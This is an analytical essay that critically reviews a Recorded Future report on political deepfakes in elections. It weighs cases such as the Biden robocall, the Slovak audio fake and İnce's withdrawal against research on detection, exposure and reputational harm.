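The video was a deepfake, but the endorsement was in the captions, which anyone could have typed. One person made the clip as a joke and others used it for competing parties, so no single objective fits it. Xi's backing might not even help a party in Taiwan, where many voters see him as a threat. The posts may have worked as jokes for people who already had a favourite. Wack and colleagues similarly argue that unrealistic deepfakes can appeal through humour or cultural references without anyone believing them.

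A simpler example is a South African deepfake from March 2024, in which Donald Trump, then out of office, appeared to support uMkhonto weSizwe, a new party, two months before a general election. The makers faked an endorsement from a famous foreigner. Few viewers would have known his real opinion of the party, if he had one.

The invented relatives appeared on TikTok in France in April 2024. Young women claiming to be nieces in the Le Pen family promoted the far-right Rassemblement National and invited viewers to follow another influencer, "Lucia Meloni". The videos' makers had put the faces of Marine Le Pen and Marion Maréchal, both politicians from the family, onto the bodies of influencers. The resemblance made the family connection believable, and the format suited younger voters, who might not watch a party broadcast.

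Insikt Group calls this impersonating family members, but the nieces did not exist. The makers used the likenesses of two real people, the politicians themselves. Its only other example is Sheikha Moza bint Nasser, the mother of Qatar's emir, whose image somebody altered for a campaign against the Qatari government. She is a real relative, but she is prominent enough to count as a public figure herself. Two cases with so little in common are not much evidence of a new tactic.

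### Plausibility, credibility and context

Recorded Future recommends that anyone who has to respond to a deepfake first assess its plausibility, credibility and context. Plausibility is how well the message fits the person's known positions and values. Credibility is how real the recording seems, including whether the person exists, whether the audience knows them, whether the language is right and whether sound and picture match. Context covers where the recording is circulating, who is promoting it and what they probably want.

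The Biden robocall gives mixed results. A request to skip the primary was somewhat plausible, since Biden had kept his name off the ballot and his party had demoted the contest. But his local supporters were asking people to vote, and the idea that a primary vote would be wasted made little sense. The call was fairly credible because the voice was familiar, the vocabulary suited Biden, and there was no picture that could expose the fake. The context was the most suspicious part, because the call came unexpectedly, two days before the polls opened, and asked Democrats not to vote.

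The test is useful as a checklist, but it has no scores and no rule for turning the answers into a decision, so two press officers could reach different conclusions about the same clip. A low result does not mean they can ignore the clip, because Recorded Future believes even implausible deepfakes can damage a reputation.

### Responding to a deepfake

Recorded Future offers five pieces of advice: act quickly, show people the real person, use copyright law, keep following the story after the fake has gone, and involve the authorities in serious cases. It says these strategies have been effective in its case studies, but it doesn't measure their effects there, and two pages earlier it says the field has few examples of effective responses.

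The example of showing the real person is Muhammad Basharat Raja, a Pakistani candidate who appeared to announce his withdrawal in a deepfake. He posted a video of himself holding a phone with the fake playing on it. Viewers could compare the two, and Raja was the best person to say whether he was still running. His reply may also have shown the fake to supporters who had not seen it. To find out whether the method works, researchers would have to compare people who saw only the fake with people who also saw the reply, and Recorded Future cites no such comparison.

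This response would not have helped Zelenska much. There was no real Bugatti employee to compare with the false one, and a video of Zelenska denying the purchase would have been her word against a stranger's. The manufacturer could answer more effectively because it could check the invoice.

A quick response has limits too. Kramer's calls had all gone out by 7:12 on Sunday evening. The White House said on Monday, the day before the vote, that the recording was fake, but a statement to the press does not necessarily reach the people who answered the phone.

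Copyright helps when a deepfake reuses somebody's footage. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the owner can send the platform a takedown notice. A broadcaster whose bulletin has been altered has a good claim, but politicians often do not own the footage of their speeches. The law would have been little help against the robocall, because Kramer wrote the words and software generated the voice.

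People can keep repeating a false story after the fake that spread it is removed, so Recorded Future advises organisations to keep monitoring what people say about the person depicted after a platform deletes the clip. Shandra (2026) describes a similar problem with a cloned website in *A Russian disinformation campaign cloned Euromaidan Press to blame Ukraine*. Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian news site, got the clone taken down in October 2026, but people who had already read its false article, which blamed Ukraine for a Russian strike on the city of Kramatorsk, could still repeat the claim.

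The report advises involving the authorities mainly in cases of scams and pornography, where police may be able to find the people responsible. The Cipher Brief (2025) proposes a broader role for the US government, in which the FBI and two other agencies would work together on deepfakes, and technology companies would help run an early warning system.

The robocall was relatively easy to trace because Kramer had paid companies that kept records, and he lived within reach of American courts, while Dougan does not. The European Union sanctioned Dougan in December 2025, and Russia awarded him a medal the same month, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*. The following summer, Storm-1516 was spreading stories about the Baltic states.

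## Whether the deepfakes affected elections

Recorded Future believes that deepfakes have changed election outcomes, for example by forcing candidates out of a race. It also believes that they do lasting damage to the reputations of the people they impersonate and weaken trust in elections generally. It judges that deepfakes have "almost certainly" (a probability of at least 95%) had a more tangible effect on elections than other uses of generative AI.

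For a deepfake to change an election result, people must see or hear it, some of them must believe it or think less of the person it depicts, and enough of them must then vote differently or stay home. Deepfakes could also reduce trust in elections, even if no single deepfake changed a vote. Recorded Future's analysts collected clips but did not measure votes, so their claims rest on a few cases and on other people's research, most of which covers only one or two of these steps.

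### Muharrem İnce's withdrawal

Recorded Future names only one candidate, Muharrem İnce, as having left a race because of a deepfake. He withdrew from Turkey's presidential election on 11 May 2023, three days before the vote and seven weeks before the dataset begins. Images from an alleged sex tape had spread on Twitter. İnce said the tape was a deepfake that used footage from "an Israeli porn site", according to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database.

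Nobody seems to have established publicly whether he was right. Police detained 17 people on suspicion of blackmail, forgery and other offences, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *17 suspects detained over fake İnce videotape*. In July 2023 an Ankara court rejected the resulting indictment, according to Turkish Minute's *Court rejects indictment on 'sex tape' scandal*. The judges found too little evidence to try the two main suspects together and asked prosecutors for more. The ruling didn't settle whether the tape was real, and the article mentions no forensic examination of it. Even if the tape was fake, it may not have been a deepfake, because someone could have attached İnce's name to footage of another man.

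İnce had grievances besides the tape. In a statement quoted by the Turkish news site Bianet, he complained of 45 days of slander, including fake receipts meant to show that he had taken money from the presidential palace. Other opposition figures had pleaded with him not to run because they feared he would split the vote against President Erdoğan. His support in the polls had fallen below 2%. Recorded Future says this fall coincided with the spread of the tape, which makes the tape look like the cause, but its source, Turkish Minute, says only that the fall coincided with his exit.

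The tape probably contributed to İnce's withdrawal. But he had few supporters left, and if the opposition was right that he was splitting its vote, his departure should have helped Erdoğan's main rival, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, who lost the runoff on 28 May. The case is evidence that a sexual smear, possibly made with AI, can help drive out a weak candidate, but not that it changed who won the election.

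### The Slovak recording

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election on 30 September 2023 (Recorded Future wrongly gives 29 September), a fake audio recording appeared online. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss electoral fraud with the journalist Monika Tódová. Both quickly denied that it was real, but a rebuttal was harder to spread because the country was in its pre-election silence, when the media may not discuss developments related to the vote. Robert Fico, who had promised to end military support for Ukraine, won the election.

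Recorded Future adds that 13% of Slovak voters reportedly made up their minds during the silence period before the 2019 European election. That figure measures late decisions in a different election, not how many people heard the recording in 2023 or what they thought of it.

Šimečka's lead in the exit polls and subsequent loss are not evidence that the recording swung the result, although some commentators thought they were. Exit polls question people who have just voted, so anyone the recording had persuaded could have told the pollsters how they voted. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, suggest that the exit polls differed from the count because distrustful Fico supporters had been unwilling to talk to pollsters.

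De Nadal and Jančárik also argue that Fico had plenty of support without the recording. Pro-Kremlin websites and social media accounts had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010, and almost four in five Slovaks regarded Russia as a traditional Slavic brother. Before the election, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. De Nadal and Jančárik therefore think it is too simple to call this the first election swung by deepfakes.

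They do not rule out that the recording had an effect, and some of their evidence could suggest that it did. People who already suspect that elections are rigged are receptive to a recording about rigging, but many of them were probably never going to vote for Šimečka.

*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues, by contrast, that the recording played a key role in galvanising disenchanted voters. This is plausible, since a story about fraud could bring Fico's sympathisers to the polls without changing anyone's preference. But the paper acknowledges that its analysis is speculative because the data were not available. The size of the effect is unknown without a comparison of turnout and vote choice between otherwise similar people who had and had not heard the recording before they voted.

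### The Fico video

Recorded Future says 22% of Slovaks reportedly saw a deepfake of Fico, posted to Facebook in February 2024, before the presidential election that March and April. It links to an article by CEDMO, a Central European research network on disinformation, on how three quarters of Slovaks see disinformation as a threat to national security, so the 22% probably comes from a survey, not Facebook's view counts. Recorded Future doesn't give the sample size or the wording of the question.

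Slovakia has about 5.4 million people, so 22% is more than a million. Some respondents may have confused this video with similar ones, since fraudsters also used the face of the country's president, Zuzana Čaputová. Even if the figure is right, it measures exposure to an investment scam. Fico was not a candidate in the presidential election, and Recorded Future offers no evidence that the video affected anyone's vote.

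### Can people recognise a deepfake?

Recorded Future relies on two experiments to show how easily deepfakes fool people. The first appears to be a small 2023 survey, from which the report takes its figures for familiar and unfamiliar faces (72.7% and 43.9% correctly identified). The 154 participants judged whether each of four videos was a deepfake. The researchers varied how familiar the people in the videos were and how many videos participants saw at a time.

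The 43.9% is lower than the 50% expected from guessing, so participants seem to have leaned towards accepting videos of strangers as real. Two thirds of participants misclassified at least one of the four videos, but this does not imply that they were poor at judging individual videos. Someone who judges each video correctly 75% of the time would still make at least one mistake in a set of four about 68% of the time.

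The claim that audio deepfakes are convincing about a quarter of the time comes from the second experiment, *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), in which 529 people listened to clips in English or Mandarin. Participants who heard one clip at a time recognised 73% of the fakes and missed 27%. They also called 32% of the genuine clips fake, so they weren't simply gullible. Others, who heard a real and a fake version of the same sentence side by side, picked out the fake 86% of the time.

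Neither experiment closely resembles an election. The participants knew that some of the material was fake and were trying to spot it. People scrolling through social media usually aren't looking for fakes, so the results probably overstate how well voters would detect deepfakes. But Mai and colleagues' experiment used generic sentences read by a woman whom participants were unlikely to know. A voter who hears a politician confess to fraud can at least consider whether the politician would say that and look for a denial.

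Better software has also made older results less useful. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,215 participants. People found political deepfakes harder to recognise when the voices came from the latest voice-generation software than when they came from voice actors. These experiments still only tested whether people believed the deepfakes were real, and a deepfake can hurt a politician even when people don't believe it.

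### Damage to reputations

The main evidence for such damage comes from a University of Amsterdam experiment with 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands, described in *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024). Researchers showed participants deepfakes of a prominent Democratic politician. Participants found a realistic deepfake with a plausible message much more credible than ones with implausible messages, but the implausible ones did more to undermine the politician's legitimacy in their eyes.

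Recorded Future uses this result to argue that deepfakes can "durably" harm public figures even when they aren't credible. The experiment supports the point about credibility. Michael Hameleers, also of the University of Amsterdam, led a team that tested durability in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026) and found less support for the claim that the harm lasts.

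Petrova (2026) explains in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that the team surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the same two countries three times over a week in 2021. Some Americans saw a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, seemed to sympathise with the people who had stormed the Capitol. Some Dutch participants saw one in which Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, seemed to give an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Viewers found these videos much less believable than genuine ones and did not change their views on the underlying issues, but they still thought less of the politicians afterwards. Fact-checks did not undo the damage to the politicians' reputations, though most of it had faded by the end of the week.

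This is evidence against lasting damage, at least from one or two viewings. But a deepfake released two days before a vote could still affect the election, because its effect would only need to last two days. A real campaign could also repeat a clip many more times. Among Americans, seeing the video twice did more damage than seeing it once, although it did not make the clip more believable.

The drop was largest among people who had liked the politician beforehand, since opponents already had a low opinion. A rival would want to discourage those supporters. But the researchers chose who saw the video. Outside an experiment, Pelosi's supporters may be the people least likely to come across such a clip or to keep watching it.

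AI may also add little to older methods of attack. In two US experiments from autumn 2020, with 5,724 respondents, deepfake videos were no more convincing than the same kind of falsehood in text or audio. They harmed the target about as much as other fake news or negative campaign adverts did, according to Gaskell's *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?* An Irish experiment compared audio, video and text versions of invented stories about two politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald, and asked participants whether they remembered the events. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reports that the deepfakes could fool people but may not have worked better than plain text.

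Sexual deepfakes may be different. In a US experiment with 1,904 participants, explicit AI images of an invented politician lowered trust in the politician and intention to vote for them. Intention to vote is closer to an electoral effect than a credibility rating is, but participants knew nothing else about the politician. Voters in a real election usually have a party loyalty and other information.

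### What voters actually came across

Most voters may never see a deepfake during an election, whereas experimenters can show one to every participant. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, therefore looked at what had spread in 2024. They found 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). The website Europarabct reports that they found 11 in total for the European Parliament and French elections.

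These counts, like Recorded Future's, depend on the rules for inclusion. Researchers who did an analysis for DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, reviewed 482 news articles and identified 14 AI cases in France alone between January and 12 July 2024. They covered a longer period and did not necessarily require that a case had gone viral.

In January 2025, Stockwell told a parliamentary committee in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* that there was "no conclusive evidence" that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected election results in 2024. He said that there was little misleading AI content compared with other misleading content, such as false statements by politicians and influencers, and that people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with the message. Both are good reasons to expect a small effect, but the Turing researchers relied on monitoring published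 material, so they did not measure votes either.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, reached a similar view after studying WIRED magazine's global collection of election deepfakes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they judged that 39 of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. These included translated speeches, parodies and messages that a candidate with laryngitis typed for a clone of his own voice to read out. Four of the other 39 were financial scams, leaving 35 deceptive political cases.

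Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that making similar deceptive content without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, for example, would have cost a few hundred dollars at most in every case. They also cite a count by the News Literacy Project, an American education group, in which cheapfakes appeared seven times as often as AI content in misinformation about the 2024 US election. In a cheapfake from India, someone removed the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

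Their cost estimates are a good argument against treating AI as the root of political misinformation, but they are little help with the question Recorded Future raises, which is whether a particular fake worked. If an actor could have imitated Šimečka for $200, AI was not essential to the Slovak recording, but the recording could still have influenced voters. The estimates are also for single items, and a campaign that wanted hundreds of versions in several languages would save far more by using AI.

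The most direct measurement of exposure comes from *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2026), which covers 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit from 24 to 29 April 2025, around the vote on 28 April. An AI-image detector flagged 5.9% of the images in these posts. The true share was probably a little higher, because the detector caught 78% of the fakes and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the real images in a test on images from the same platforms.

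Politically harmful deepfakes drew only 0.1% of views on X, and deepfakes of all kinds drew 0.5%. Just under half of the deepfakes were harmless or not political. But realistic fabricated images, which could pass for news, drew more views than most other categories of political deepfakes.

Livernoche and colleagues studied still images, which Recorded Future's definition excludes, and did not look for faked audio or video. They also left out accounts with fewer than 100 followers and could not see private messages. Within those limits, their result makes a large electoral effect hard to believe. Material with 0.1% of the views would have to be extremely persuasive to change a national result, and the experiments suggest it is about as persuasive as an ordinary attack.

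### What these studies could miss

De Nadal and Jančárik give three reasons not to dismiss deepfakes on this kind of evidence. First, propagandists increasingly use messaging apps that such counts largely miss, and the Slovak recording appears to have circulated widely on pro-Fico Telegram channels. Second, studies that find people consume little misinformation often cover a limited range of countries, and people in low-trust countries such as Slovakia may rely more on alternative sources. Third, politicians can give a fake a much larger audience. Fico kept quiet about the recording, but other prominent Slovak politicians shared it.

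These are reasons to doubt the low estimates, but they don't establish a high one, because messages nobody can count might have reached very few people. The objection is strongest for small or close contests. Stockwell considers local and regional elections more vulnerable than national ones, since voters may have less fixed opinions of the candidates and fewer fact-checkers are watching.

Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, finds no documented case from the major 2024 elections in which a deepfake video decisively changed the result. She limits this conclusion to video and treats the Slovak audio as the most cited possible exception. She also accepts that the absence of a disaster so far does not rule out a future one, and that her incident data lean towards English-speaking and Western countries. She argues that journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users usually caught the fakes,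 rather than detection software, and cites Felix Simon and Sacha Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) in support.

Raza argues that deepfakes have done their serious harm outside elections, through sexual images of private individuals and fraud with cloned voices. Scams are the largest category in Recorded Future's data, which fits this argument better than the report's headline claim does.

The surge in AI adverts before the 2026 US midterms does not show whether deepfakes affect elections, because spending measures how heavily campaigns promoted the adverts rather than how the adverts affected voters. Researchers could test this by randomly showing some voters a deepfake of a candidate and others a conventional advert with the same message, then comparing how they voted. Without the conventional advert, they could mistake the effect of the attack itself for the effect of AI.

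### Trust in elections

Recorded Future's third claim, about trust, is the hardest to test. The clearest example is the rumour about Mark Matlock, which shows suspicion in one British constituency after the vote. Stockwell adds that some users were unsure whether election material they saw was real. Neither source measures whether people trusted elections less after encountering deepfakes. In Slovakia, trust was already very low before the recording appeared, so the deepfake may have benefited from distrust more than it added to it.

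There is better evidence that awareness of deepfakes could make people distrust genuine recordings. The participants who called about a third of genuine recordings fake had just learned that some of the clips were fake. A politician caught on a real recording could exploit the same suspicion by calling it a deepfake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Recorded Future expects candidates to do this.

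Warnings about deepfakes can feed the same suspicion. Stockwell partly blames exaggerated talk about AI threats for the kind of climate in which the Matlock rumour spread. Matlock received online abuse because of the rumour. De Nadal and Jančárik also worry about governments, several of which have used laws against false news to punish publishers, with penalties that include prison.
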